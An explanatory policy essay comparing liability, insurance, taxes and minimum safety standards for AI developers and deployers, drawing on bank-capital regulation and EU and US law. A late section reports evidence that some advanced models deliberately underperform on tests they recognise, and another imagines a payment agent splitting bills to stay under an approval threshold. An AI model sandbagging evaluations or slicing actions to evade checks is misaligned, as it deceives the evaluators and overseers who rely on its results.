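*Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984) lists four factors that determine whether liability or regulation controls a risk better: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay for all the harm, whether anyone would sue, and what each system costs to run.

Liability lets deployers choose their own safeguards, and they know some things about their risks that an official does not. Firm B's managers, for example, know which accounts their agent can reach. In a 2025 survey of the Lloyd's insurance market, cited in CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), even insurers said it was not always clear whether a client was using AI at all. But a deployer can't look inside the model it rents, and an official who collects reports from 100 firms may recognise an attack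 that each firm has seen only once.

Many small deployers could not pay the damages they might owe, which favours regulating them over relying on liability. Contracts add to the problem by limiting what deployers can recover from model suppliers. OpenAI's standard business terms cap its liability to a customer at the fees paid in the previous twelve months, and CSIS reports that other suppliers offer similar terms. If Firm B pays $200,000 a year for its agent and an accident costs it $4 million, it can recover at most $200,000 from a supplier with such terms, even if a fault in the model caused the accident. Several large suppliers protect customers against intellectual property claims, but not against claims over fraud or injury.

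Many victims would never sue. If an agent's error costs 5,000 people $40 each, the total harm is $200,000, but few of them would hire a lawyer over $40. Larger losses can be hard to trace to one company, and Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, adds that liability is harder to establish across borders. Suppose a company in Southeast Asia builds a medical chatbot on an American model and it gives dangerous advice. The local company's liability may be fairly clear, but the American developer's is not. The European Commission proposed a directive on AI liability in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025.

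However, lawsuits over AI rose almost elevenfold between 2021 and 2025, according to a study cited in Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026). Most concerned issues such as copyright, privacy, discrimination and statements to investors, so they provide little evidence about whether the victims of a faulty payment agent would get their money back.

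The costs of running each system are harder to compare. For liability, Shavell counts legal services, the time of the people involved and the operation of the courts. These costs arise only after someone is hurt, whereas inspectors must visit even careful firms. Liability is therefore probably cheaper for the thousands of deployers whose systems can do little damage. It becomes expensive if accidents are common and experts have to reconstruct what an agent did, especially if the firm kept no log.

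In the 1983 working-paper version of *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, Shavell concludes that liability should be the main control on the kinds of accident that typically lead to private lawsuits, while serious hazards to health or the environment need direct limits. A travel agency's chatbot that misquotes a refund belongs in the first group, but an AI agent that moves other people's money for a firm with few assets is closer to the second.

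### When insurers make firms safer

An insurer that pays for accidents has its own reason to prevent them. It can inspect a client, charge more for weak safeguards, or refuse cover until the client improves. But insurance also creates moral hazard, and Trout argues that it reduces harm only when the insurer's efforts outweigh that hazard.

In the spending model, how much a firm spends on safeguards depends heavily on its insurance premium. The table shows what the 2% firm, which owns $20 million and could do $1,000 million of harm, would spend under different policies. Where the premium depends on safeguards, it equals the claims the insurer expects to pay.

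| Insurance | Spending on safeguards | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|
| None | $0.7 million | $50 million |
| Full cover, same premium whatever the safeguards | Nothing | $100 million |
| $50 million of cover on top of the firm's assets, premium depends on safeguards | $1.9 million | $14 million |
| Full cover, premium depends on safeguards | $4.6 million | $1 million |

The firm would not choose the policy in the last row, because safeguards and the premium would cost it $5.6 million, compared with $1.7 million in safeguards and expected losses without insurance. The firms that do the most harm therefore have the least reason to buy good insurance, which is the main argument for making it compulsory.

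American Nuclear Insurers, which covers US nuclear plants, most closely resembles the last row. It employs nuclear engineers, inspects the plants and sets premiums partly by what the inspectors find. Trout thinks it helps that this insurer specialises and has a monopoly on some compulsory cover. An insurer with competitors may pay to make a client safer and then lose that client to a cheaper rival. He also cites studies of pollution insurance, in which cover for frequent small releases did little good and sometimes made firms less careful, while cover for disasters such as oil spills tended to make them more careful.

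Cyber insurance is a less encouraging precedent. Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff concluded in a 2025 study, summarised by CSIS, that insurers competed on price and breadth of cover, enforced their security requirements inconsistently, and arguably helped to finance criminals by reimbursing ransoms. CSIS, whose sponsor promotes independent checks on AI systems, blames these problems on the lack of a reliable way to verify clients' security. Insurers have the same difficulty with AI, so a policy sold today could easily resemble the second row of the table.

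Trout replies that insurers need not measure every risk precisely. They can make cover conditional on a safeguard, such as protection against prompt injection. They can also set premiums by a firm's size and industry, which would discourage risky uses even if it did not reward careful firms. But negligence law limits what insurers gain from further improvements, because in practice courts often compare a firm's care with what is usual in its industry. An insurer therefore has good reason to bring a careless client up to that level, but less reason to pay for research that would raise it for everyone.

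### Insurers have begun to exclude AI

Verisk, whose subsidiary ISO writes standard policy wording for US insurers, introduced three exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. Its definition of generative AI, quoted in Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, includes any trained system that can create content or responses. That would include nearly every product built on a language model. The broadest exclusion removes a company's general liability cover for bodily injury, property damage, and harms such as defamation arising from generative AI.

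The payments lost at Firm B would more likely fall under a policy for professional errors. The insurer W.R. Berkley has drafted a much wider exclusion for such policies, which applies to any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI. Under that wording, an allegation that AI was used could be enough to exclude a claim from cover.

More than 60 US insurers have asked state regulators to approve AI exclusions, and CSIS reports that regulators granted over 80% of requests. Approval doesn't oblige an insurer to use an exclusion, and AIG has said it has no current plans to use its own, but other insurers have started using theirs. *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) reported in August that 2,369 records of generative AI exclusions were in force, with no replacement cover on the regulated standard market. By September, the ISO exclusion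 was on thousands of policies (Rosanes, *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies*, 2026).

Some British insurers, however, are adding explicit AI cover, according to Law360's *UK Carriers Tackle 'Silent AI' In Policy Updates*, and specialist firms sell policies of up to $25 million or $50 million. A lawyer interviewed by Insurance Journal expects exclusions to spread quickly but thinks some insurers will charge for the risk instead. Legal scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey argue that fears about uninsurable AI will prove exaggerated, because existing policies pay some claims and a dedicated market is likely to develop.

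Losing insurance could make a large retailer more careful, because it would have to pay for its own accidents. A firm with few assets would gain much less reason to take care, and its victims would lose an insurer that might have paid them. CSIS warns that many businesses treat an activity they can't insure as forbidden. But it also expects small deployers and consumers to end up with much of the uninsured risk, which could happen only if many small firms went ahead without insurance.

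### Compulsory insurance for a few developers

Trout compares two forms of compulsory insurance. In the broad, shallow version, many developers and deployers must carry perhaps $100 million of cover for a wide range of accidents, but insurers are allowed to exclude catastrophes. He expects this to achieve little. Insurers would compete for customers and wait for claims before studying the risk closely, while the largest companies would insure themselves through subsidiaries with no reason to challenge them.

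Trout prefers to require insurance only from the few developers of the most advanced models, but to require at least about $2 billion of it. The policies would have to cover catastrophes that insurers normally exclude, such as failures of critical infrastructure and biological attacks. A developer could not use its own subsidiary as the insurer. Trout expects ordinary insurers to refuse cover much above $500 million, so the government would encourage the developers to form a mutual, an insurer that its customers own. It would also threaten to make the insurance industry form a joint insurer if the developers did not form a mutual. A mutual could inspect its members and pay for safety research that benefits them all.

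Trout estimates that any company can buy at most about $20 billion of cover from commercial insurers. He bases this on the largest existing policies, for airlines and nuclear operators, so it is an upper limit for risks that insurers know well. Insurers offer far less for AI. OpenAI reportedly had up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks in October 2025, or 1.5% of Trout's limit.

Insurers are cautious partly because a single flaw could produce claims from many clients. An insurer that covered all the harm from the 100 payment companies that share a flaw would pay an average of $20 million a year, but it would owe about $2 billion in the year the flaw appeared. CSIS suggests that Congress prepare a scheme like the one for US nuclear accidents, in which private insurance pays first, then an industry fund, and the government pays only for what remains.

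Trout's preferred scheme might make leading developers safer, but it would not reach Firm B. The broad version would reach Firm B, which is a reason to take it more seriously than he does. If the premium depended on safeguards, a $50 million policy would cut the 2% firm's expected harm by more than two thirds. Otherwise, Trout's pessimism about the broad version would be justified.

### The government as insurer

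No insurer could pay for a disaster that did trillions of dollars of damage. Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, proposed that the government cover such disasters and charge developers a fee in advance for training any model that uses more than a certain amount of computing power. Officials would set the fee by estimating the harm from each kind of disaster and asking experts, including the developers, how likely it was.

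Developers would want to understate the danger, so the survey would pay a bonus for answers that turned out to be more common than respondents had predicted. Under this method, called the Bayesian Truth Serum, respondents do best by answering honestly if they have no stronger reason to lie and expect most others to be honest. Officials could also ignore a developer's own answers when setting its fee.

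The basis for a fee affects whether it encourages care. US nuclear operators used to pay the government according to a plant's maximum power, which gave them no reason to run it more carefully. Trout's fee could have a similar fault, because it rises with computing power. Unless the survey also compared safeguards, careful and careless developers would pay the same for models of the same size. For the worst disasters, which would leave nobody to compensate, the fee would in effect be a tax on risk. Trout does not intend the scheme to replace regulation completely.

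### Why a tax misses the optimists

Economists often recommend taxing an activity by the amount of harm it does to others. A government can collect such a tax after the harm, which works much like liability, or beforehand, based on the harm it expects. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) shows that both approaches can fail when developers are more optimistic than the regulator and the regulator can't observe their beliefs.

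Like the optimist in the earlier example, a firm that underestimates the risk spends too little on safeguards even if it must pay for all the harm it does. If it thinks an accident is a tenth as likely as it really is, it spends $2.3 million, half the best amount, and leaves $10 million of expected harm. A tax of ten times the harm would correct this firm's spending, but it would also lead a realistic firm to spend too much, $6.9 million. The regulator cannot tell which firm is which.

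A tax collected before any harm occurs does better, because it is based on the regulator's estimate of the risk. If the firm paid tax on all the expected harm remaining after its safeguards, and nothing afterwards, it would spend the right amount, $4.6 million, whatever it believed about the risk. If it expected to pay half through liability and half through the tax, its optimism would affect only the liability half, and it would spend $4.0 million and leave $1.8 million of expected harm. To close the remaining gap, the regulator would have to charge optimistic firms more, but every firm would then claim to be pessimistic to lower its tax.

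That gap is small, so hidden beliefs are not a strong objection to an advance tax in this example. A stronger, practical objection is that officials would have to inspect each firm's safeguards and know how much risk each one removed to calculate the tax. If they knew that much, they could also set a good minimum standard.

Guerreiro and colleagues identify another problem when a developer can test a product on a limited group of users. An optimistic developer expects good results, so it overestimates the trial's value and includes too many people. No single tax rate leads every developer to choose the right trial size. In their model, a tax that takes all the revenue from a harmful product can still keep it off the market after the trial.

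### A limited trial, then a decision

Guerreiro and colleagues propose limits on use instead. If the regulator expects the benefits to exceed the harm, the developer may release the product to everyone. Otherwise, the developer may release it only to a limited number of users. Once the results are public, the regulator either approves a full release or orders the developer to withdraw the product.

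Suppose a product would benefit each of a million users by $50, but its harm to other people is equally likely to be $20 or $100 per user. The average harm is $60 per user, so a full release would lose $10 million on average. A trial with 1,000 users would lose only $10,000 on average. If the trial shows that the harm is $20, a full release then gains $30 million. If it shows that the harm is $100, the regulator stops the product. The trial is worth about $15 million on average. A developer that ignored the harm would release the product to everyone at once.

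The regulator doesn't need to know what the developer believes, because an optimistic developer will sell as much as the limit allows. The scheme also works when developers can't pay for all the harm, whereas a tax collected afterwards fails in that case.

This result depends on favourable conditions. Success in the model is defined by the regulator's beliefs, so the regulator's needless fear cannot count as a mistake. The trial must also reveal the harm while the developer can still withdraw the product. A flaw that does most of its damage when 100 companies fail together might look minor in a trial with 1,000 users. A regulator could examine a few leading models in this way, but not every travel agency's chatbot. Guerreiro and colleagues accept that liability and taxes work well when developers know much more than the regulator, the two sides largely agree about the risk, and courts can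 make developers pay.

### Which tools to use with a floor

Liability works best alongside a minimum standard. *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (Shavell, 1984) finds that neither liability nor regulation is always better, and that using both is generally best because regulators lack information about individual firms and some injurers escape lawsuits or cannot pay.

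Suppose a minimum standard required every firm in the spending model to spend at least $2.3 million. The 2% firm would have to spend more, while liability would keep the 50% firm at $3.9 million. If the standard replaced liability, the 50% firm could cut its spending to $2.3 million, which would raise its expected harm from $2 million to $10 million. A minimum standard can also make liability work better. If the standard required Firm B to keep a permanent log, its customers could more easily prove what went wrong.

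A minimum standard would be less necessary if deployers paid a tax in advance based on inspections of their safeguards, or had to buy insurance with premiums that depended on those safeguards. An insurer might cover Firm B only if an employee approved each payment, which would amount to a private minimum standard. But Firm B could then look for a less demanding insurer, unless the law set minimum conditions for cover.

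## When does a minimum standard raise safety, and when does it backfire?

A legal minimum stops Firm B from shopping around for an undemanding insurer, but it improves safety only if firms obey it and other firms don't reduce their own safeguards in response.

### A $3 million floor

Suppose the law requires each of the three firms in the spending model to spend at least $3 million on safeguards:

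| Share of the harm the firm pays | Spending without the floor | Spending with the floor | Expected harm without the floor | Expected harm with the floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $3.9 million | $3.9 million | $2 million | $2 million |
| 10% | $2.3 million | $3.0 million | $10 million | $5 million |
| 2% | $0.7 million | $3.0 million | $50 million | $5 million |
| Total | $6.9 million | $9.9 million | $62 million | $12 million |

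The 50% firm already does more than the law requires, so it changes nothing. The other two spend $3 million more between them, and expected harm falls by $50 million. Nine tenths of the improvement comes from the 2% firm.

That firm also has the most to gain from cheating. If it files a false report and keeps spending $0.7 million, total expected harm falls only to $57 million. Honest compliance would raise its own expected costs, including accidents, by $1.4 million, compared with $0.2 million for the 10% firm. If inspectors catch one cheat in five, the fine must therefore exceed about $7 million for cheating to cost the firm more than complying. If they catch one in twenty, the fine must exceed $28 million, but the firm owns only $20 million. Fines may therefore fail to deter a firm that has too little money to be deterred by lawsuits, unless inspectors come often or can order it to switch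 the agent off.

A floor can also be too high. Above $4.6 million, each extra dollar of required spending prevents less than a dollar of harm. Raising the floor from $4.6 million to $6 million would cost the three firms $4.2 million and prevent $2.3 million of harm. Even with a $6 million floor, the firms and the public in this example would be far better off than with no floor.

That conclusion depends on all three agents being equally dangerous. The firm whose agent could do at most $20 million of harm, all of which it would pay for, already spends the right amount, $0.7 million. The floor would make it spend $2.3 million more to prevent $0.9 million of harm.

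A costly minimum standard may also lead a firm to give up its agent. If the 2% firm's agent earned $3 million, honest compliance would turn its expected profit into a small loss. Shutting down the agent is a good result if the agent does society more harm than good, but a bad one if customers would have gained, say, $10 million from it.

### How a weak rule can lower safety

The example assumes that the developer does the same safety work whatever the law requires of deployers. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, drop this assumption. They model a developer that builds a general-purpose system and a deployer that adapts it for a particular use. Events happen in this order:

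1. The regulator announces a minimum level of safety for the developer, the deployer or both.
2. The two firms agree how to split their revenue. The developer's share is δ.
3. The developer brings the system to safety level β₀, which costs it c₀ · β₀².
4. The deployer raises the level to β₁, which costs it c₁ · (β₁ − β₀)².
5. Customers pay r · β₁, and the firms split the money.

Either firm can refuse to take part, and then neither earns anything. Otherwise their profits are

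developer: δ · r · β₁ − c₀ · β₀²

deployer: (1 − δ) · r · β₁ − c₁ · (β₁ − β₀)².

Because the costs are squared, each further improvement costs a firm more than the last. The table applies these formulas to a simple case in which r, c₀ and c₁ are all 1 and the firms split the revenue equally:

| Minimum safety level | Developer adds | Deployer adds | Final safety | Developer's profit | Deployer's profit |
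|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| 0.49 for the deployer | 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| 0.60 for the deployer | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.297 | 0 |
| 0.50 for the developer | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.313 |
| 0.50 for the developer, 1.00 for the deployer | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

With no rule, the developer has a good reason to contribute. If it did nothing, the deployer would still add only 0.25, and both the product's safety and the revenue would halve. A rule that requires the deployer to reach 0.49 removes this reason, because the developer can do nothing and rely on the deployer to meet the standard alone. The deployer accepts this because it still makes a tiny profit, and final safety falls from 0.50 to 0.49.

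The drop can be larger, because with these numbers any standard between 0.375 and 0.50 for the deployer alone has the same effect. A standard of 0.38, for example, would cut safety by about a quarter. Below 0.375, the developer would lose more revenue than it saved, so nothing would change. A standard of 0.50 or more cannot push safety below its old level as long as both firms stay in the market.

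Laufer and colleagues prove that in this kind of game, if each firm gets part of the revenue, there is always some weak standard that backfires when applied to the deployer alone. In their own worked example, the firms renegotiate the revenue split after the regulator announces the 0.49 standard. The developer then gets 88% of the revenue and does half of the safety work, but final safety is again 0.49.

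If a law required an employee to check every payment made by an AI payment agent, the developer might put less work into teaching the agent to resist hidden instructions, since the employee would catch most of the bad invoices. The agent would then be more dangerous in any job the law did not cover.

### Why both firms may want a stronger rule

When the regulator sets a high enough standard for both firms, each doubles its safety work and earns 0.250 instead of 0.188. A private promise to do the same work would fail. Once the developer had added 0.50, the deployer would earn 0.313 by adding only 0.25, but 0.250 by adding the 0.50 it had promised. The developer can foresee that it would then earn only 0.125, less than with no agreement, so it never does the extra work. An enforced standard makes the promise believable, and Laufer and colleagues suggest that this may be why some companies call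 for regulation.

In simulations of nearly 50,000 games, the firms invested in performance as well as safety. Weak standards aimed mainly at the deployer again backfired, while the standards that helped both firms burdened them about equally. In an example with one developer and three deployers, a standard for deployers alone lowered safety in two of the three fields of use. Adding a standard for the developer prevented this.

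These results rest on strong assumptions. The model assumes that customers pay more for a safer product, so it leaves out harm to strangers, which is the main reason for having a minimum standard. It also assumes that every firm obeys the rules and that the two firms' safety work is interchangeable. Interchangeability may be roughly true of training an AI to refuse bad requests, but it is not true of keeping a permanent log. If the law requires Firm B to keep a log, the developer has little safety work of its own to drop in response.

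In Tsoy's model, a minimum standard for deployers does not backfire. A standard no higher than the level they already reach changes nothing, and a higher one never reduces the developer's investment. Laufer and colleagues reach a different result, which Tsoy attributes to their simple cost formula and to their leaving out competition between deployers and the details of bargaining.

The two models also differ in the order of events, which may matter more in practice. In Tsoy's model, the developer does its safety work before it negotiates fees, so deployers pay it less if it does less. In the other model, the firms fix their shares first, and the developer keeps its percentage even if it does no safety work. A weak rule is therefore more likely to backfire when a deployer commits before it knows how safe the AI model will be, for instance under a contract that lets the developer replace the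 AI model later.

Despite this disagreement, both papers give reasons to include the developer. Tsoy finds that a moderate standard for the developer can raise the whole industry's profit by correcting its tendency to invest too little, while a standard for deployers may raise or lower it. Neither paper has data on real firms, and both assume perfect enforcement.

### When banks measured their own risk

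Regulators observe safety less directly in practice than in these models, because they often depend on figures from the firms they regulate. The best evidence of what can go wrong comes from banking.

Under Basel I, the first international agreement on bank capital (1988), banks sorted their assets into a few broad classes, each with a fixed capital requirement. Loans to financially sound and risky companies could fall into the same class, so banks had reason to prefer the riskier loans, which paid more interest and required no more capital. From 2007, Basel II let banks estimate each loan's risk with their own models, subject to their supervisors' approval.

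Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2022), in *The limits of model-based regulation*, found that German banks systematically understated risk under this system, and that banks with more to gain understated it more. An earlier version, *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (2021), explains how they could tell. Supervisors approved the models one group of loans at a time, over several years. A company might therefore have loans from two banks when only one bank's estimate yet determined the capital required for its loan. Both banks had to estimate the probability that the company would default within a year.

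For the same company in the same year, banks' risk estimates were 22% to 29% lower when they were used to set required capital than when they were not. This reduced the required capital by 12.5% to 17.5%. Yet the banks lost at least as much on the loans with the lower estimates and charged similar or higher interest on them. Bad luck is an unlikely explanation for the losses, because the banks were charging borrowers for risk that they did not report.

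The pattern also fits the banks' incentives. Banks understated risk most for their safest borrowers, where a small change in the estimate saved the most capital under the formula. Banks that were short of capital reported lower risk estimates than others, as did banks that did a lot of lending relative to their other business. The results were stronger under a version of the system that let banks make more of the estimates themselves. Behn and colleagues calculate that banks would have needed €34.7 billion more capital for these loans, an increase of 76%, if regulators had used actual default rates.

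A bank had to use a model internally for at least three years before the model could count, and validate it every year afterwards. But many banks had more than 100 models with thousands of parameters, too many for supervisors to check thoroughly.

The banks did not necessarily commit fraud, either. The estimate for an existing loan did not change significantly when the loan moved to the new system, but the understatement was worse for loans made after the reform. The researchers compare this to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people have a reason to influence it. The problem also seemed smaller for the few companies with an outside credit rating, perhaps because a supervisor could easily compare the bank's estimate with that rating.

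Behn and colleagues do not assess whether the reform did more harm than good, because the banks that used their own models also lent more, which may have benefited borrowers. The evidence is indirect but discouraging for AI. A developer that tests its own model and reports the results has a similar reason to be optimistic, and usually faces much less supervision than a German bank did.

### The output floor and its retreat

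In 2017 the Basel Committee, which sets international standards for national regulators to adopt, agreed to limit how far banks could lower their capital requirements by using their own models. Mehta (2026) explains in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* that this *output floor* was a response to gaming. To calculate its requirement, a bank multiplies each asset by a risk weight and adds up the results. The total from its own models may not fall below 72.5% of the total under the regulators' standard method. If the standard method gives $100 billion and the bank's models give $60 billion, the bank must use $72.5 billion.

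The output floor limits how much a bank can gain by understating risk, but doesn't eliminate the gain. A bank whose honest total would match the standard one could understate it by more than a quarter before reaching the floor. Behn and colleagues found a smaller average gap than this for the same borrower. The floor also has a drawback, because a bank whose loans really are very safe gets no credit for making them even safer.

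US regulators now propose to drop the 72.5% limit. They included it in their 2023 proposal but left it out of the one they issued in March, according to *Basel III Endgame Evolution* (2026), a summary by the law firm Simpson Thacher. Removing the limit matters less than it might seem to, because the largest banks would use a single, mostly standardised calculation. They could use their own models only for trading risk, with approval for each trading desk.

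But a bank's own judgement would still matter elsewhere. If the bank rated a company as a good credit risk, a loan to that company would get a risk weight of 65% instead of 100%. The company would not need publicly traded shares, as it would have under the 2023 proposal. German banks understated risk when they had a similar opportunity.

Federal Reserve officials disagree about the retreat from Basel III. *US blows the floors off Basel III* reports that Michael Barr, a Fed governor, criticised "downward deviations" from the agreement, while Michelle Bowman, the vice chair for supervision, rejected "blind adherence" to global standards. National Mortgage News' *Basel, G-SIB proposals lower bank capital across the board* reports that Barr estimated the package, together with other recent and proposed changes, would reduce the largest banks' core capital by nearly 6%, or $60 billion. EconoTimes'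 *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework* reported that the rules were not yet final on December 1, 2026, but that Bowman expected to complete them shortly.

*Europe's next chore* (Wilkes, 2026) reports that the US decision left the European Union with difficult choices. By November, the EU had several options for rewriting its output floor. *Rewriting the output floor* (Walker, 2026) reports that making temporary relief permanent would bring the largest reduction by 2033. Britain's version of the reforms, Basel 3.1, will affect its banks unevenly. *UK banks face divergent Basel 3.1 capital outcomes* (Mok, 2026) reports that Lloyds expects to benefit in two ways, while an increase in Barclays' risk-weighted assets could offset relief elsewhere.

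Nine years after the agreement, the prospects for the same minimum standard differ from place to place. One regulator's retreat has put pressure on another. Similarly, a rival's weak safeguards can give an AI developer a reason to relax its own.

### What could an AI floor measure?

Bank capital is unusually convenient to regulate because it absorbs losses whatever their cause, and accountants can check how much of it a bank has. Mehta acknowledges that AI has no equivalent. No accounting rule combines a system's capabilities into an auditable total, and no market continually reprices a developer's risk. If the safeguards fail, no central bank can step in with emergency loans.

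A regulator could instead count the tests that a system passes. But a developer can train a model to do well on a known test without making it safer in other situations, and Mehta cites evidence that some advanced models deliberately underperform on tests that they recognise. The regulator could also check whether a firm has particular controls, such as approvals and logs. These are much easier to check, but an approval step does little if the employee approves every request.

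Counting incidents comes closest to measuring harm, but it can reward firms for not looking for them. Serious accidents are also too rare to judge one firm by. If the 2% firm has a 5% chance of an accident each year, it has a 60% chance of going ten years without one.

For some dangers, an inspector can test the control itself. Trial invoices could reveal a weakness shared by many firms, but they can also test a single firm. Suppose an inspector secretly sends a payment company 20 fraudulent invoices and requires it to stop at least 16. A company that stops 90% of such invoices would pass about 96% of the time, while one that stops half would pass less than 1% of the time. The test takes days instead of decades and works whether the company uses employees or software. However, it covers only the kinds of fraud the inspector thinks of, and some disasters can't be staged safely.

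Mehta proposes broader measures for the systems that leading developers use internally. To estimate how much damage a model could do, one measure multiplies the computing power used to train it, its freedom to act, and the number of systems and people it can reach. A powerful but completely isolated model would otherwise score almost zero, so Mehta would set a minimum value for reach.

Another measure counts the hours that experts spend trying to make a model misbehave. Each hour counts for more if the expert is independent and has good access:

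counted hours = hours × independence × access.

Mehta suggests, for illustration, an access weight of 1.0 for experts who can examine the model's inner workings and 0.2 for those who can only send it requests. A hundred hours of work by fully independent experts would count as 100 hours with full access to the inner workings and 20 with requests alone. A third score measures how consistently the model behaves safely under pressure. Models with worse scores would face stricter controls, such as more audits or less access to tools.

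Nobody has tested the scheme. Mehta objects that it could resemble bank regulation but lack the conditions that make bank regulation work, and so give false assurance. The reply is that pilots should test and correct the measures before anyone relies on them. Until then, the measures are better suited to deciding which systems to inspect than to proving that any system is safe.

### How firms would game it

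Mehta considers gaming the most important weakness in the scheme and borrows the remedy from banking. Regulators would publish standard tables for scoring a model, and a developer would disclose both its own score and the standard one. Outside auditors could check the inputs, with penalties for serious misreporting. The German evidence on outside credit ratings offers some support, since banks seemed more careful where someone could compare their figures with another estimate.

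A simpler rule gives firms fewer chances to understate their risks. Behn and colleagues think their results support simple rules that leave banks little discretion. But firms can also game simple rules, by changing what they do instead of what they report. Basel I invited this by treating sound and shaky borrowers alike. Similarly, if a law required human approval only for payments above $1,000, a company could let its agent split a $5,000 bill into six smaller payments.

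The simple rule looks better for payment agents, because an inspector can see from the log that a bill has been split. There may be no simple rule for judging whether a new model could help someone make a weapon, so independent testers matter more there.

### Outdated rules and captured regulators

Bank rules take years to agree and more years to apply, while AI capabilities can change within weeks or months. Requiring an independent check on new recipients could remain useful for several generations of models, but a rule that names a particular filter may soon force firms to buy something useless. Mehta proposes reviews at least once a year, with a faster procedure for new dangers. In its *Response to Consultation*, submitted to the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, the advocacy group Better Markets asks for a review at least every 18 to 24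 months, and after major advances or incidents.

Waiting for the technology to settle can leave the newest systems without the guidance that applies to older, better understood ones. Better Markets points out that when US bank regulators revised their guidance on models in April 2026, they left out generative AI and AI agents as "novel and rapidly evolving".

Frequent revisions give companies more chances to influence the rules by lobbying, hiring former officials and helping to draft the wording. Mehta proposes requiring officials to wait before joining a developer, disclosing their private meetings with companies, and giving the regulator enough technical staff to check claims itself. A government could also abuse the regulator's powers, for instance to spy on developers or punish those out of political favour. Mehta's remedies include limiting how officials may use the data and setting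 an expiry date on the powers, so that legislators have to renew them.

In Laufer and colleagues' model, as the table shows, the developer earns most when the rule applies only to the deployer. A developer might therefore sincerely support regulation and still lobby for a version that weakens its own reason to be careful. Such lobbying would suggest capture. The American retreat from the output floor is weaker evidence of it, because officials can disagree in good faith about how much capital banks need.

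### The cost to small firms

A safeguard that costs $1 million takes 10% of revenue at a company with $10 million in sales, but 0.1% at one with $1 billion. Complex rules put smaller companies at a greater disadvantage. Under a reform meant to match banks' capital to their risk, only 45 of the 1,603 German banks in the study by Behn and colleagues adopted their own risk models, partly because the system was so expensive to run. Those banks then increased their lending by about 9% relative to the others, so the reform helped the largest banks grow at the expense of smaller ones.

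Mehta would reduce the burden by basing requirements on a developer's capabilities and reach, and by offering small developers free compliance tools, grants and supervised trials. This makes sense for a start-up whose model can do little damage. But a small deployer can rent one of the most capable models and connect it to thousands of bank accounts. It is also less likely than a large firm to be able to pay damages, so exempting small firms would excuse many of those that most need a minimum standard.

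Better Markets therefore argues that the risk of a particular use should determine the minimum oversight, whatever the size of the firm. On this view, a two-person company whose chatbot only suggests restaurants would need almost no oversight, but the same company would need approvals and a log if its agent could pay bills. Developers could lower the cost by building these controls into their products. With HubSpot's agent builder, for example, a small firm pays for an employee's time but does not have to design the approval system.

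## Which minimum safeguards does the law require, and which are proposed?

A law can require a company to publish a safety plan, to follow a certain process, or to reach a certain level of protection. For a payment company, that could mean publishing its policy on AI agents, having an employee check each payment, or stopping at least 16 of 20 fraudulent invoices that an inspector sends as a test. Only the required process and the required level of protection are minimum safeguards, and a required process can be a weak one.

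Most of the rules that legislators have passed or proposed apply to developers, and Firm B would escape nearly all of them.

### What European law asks of deployers

The EU's AI Act comes closest to a general floor for deployers. Its most detailed duties concern uses that it classes as high-risk, such as hiring and credit scoring. Under Article 26, a company that deploys a high-risk system must:

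- follow the developer's instructions
- put people with the right competence, training and authority in charge of overseeing the system
- monitor how the system works, and stop using it and alert the developer and the authorities if it may endanger people's health, safety or rights
- keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, if the deployer controls them

Developers of high-risk systems have separate duties. The Global City's *AI in financial services* (2026), a report for the finance industry, lists risk management, data governance, technical documentation and human oversight among them. In Laufer and colleagues' model, the developer leaves all the safety work to the deployer. Developers have less room to do that under the Act because it covers both firms.

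These are mostly process rules. The developer must also achieve an "appropriate level" of accuracy and security, but the Act leaves the details to technical standards.

Firm B would probably not have to do any of this, because the list of high-risk uses includes credit scoring and the pricing of life and health insurance, but not paying customers' bills. An agent that can empty an account may therefore face lighter rules than a program that helps decide who gets a loan.

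The Act also applies to firms outside Europe if people in the EU use or are affected by their systems' output, as when a US bank uses AI to lend to EU residents. The Global City complains that running a different version of a system in each jurisdiction is impractical, so financial firms apply the EU's rules across the whole company. A supporter of minimum safeguards could see this as an advantage, since one strict regulator can raise standards in places that have no rule.

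The duties for high-risk systems are not yet in force. They were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment called the Digital Omnibus delayed them to December 2, 2027 for the listed uses and August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as machinery (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026).

The same amendment banned "nudification" apps, which make sexual images of real people without their consent. The ban also covers AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. It took effect on December 2, 2026, according to the European Commission's announcement, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*. A ban suits such products because the people they harm gain nothing from them and no approval step would make them acceptable. It would not work well for payment agents, because most customers want these agents to be available and work safely.

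### American states regulate the developers

In the United States, the states have passed the main laws on advanced AI models. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 1, 2026. It requires developers to publish risk assessments and safety disclosures and to report incidents, and it protects employees who report wrongdoing (Center Forward, 2026). The largest developers must also follow the safety frameworks they publish.

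SB 53 replaced SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. Gluck (2025), in *Comparison of California’s SB 53 and New York’s RAISE Act*, notes that SB 53 has much in common with the RAISE Act, which New York's legislature passed in June 2025. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus on requiring developers to adopt and publish safety frameworks, with similar bills in Illinois, Michigan and Massachusetts.

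These laws make a voluntary framework enforceable, but the company still writes it. An Illinois bill awaiting Governor JB Pritzker's decision in June 2026 would go further by requiring an independent auditor to check whether a developer is complying with its own policies (Fortune, 2026).

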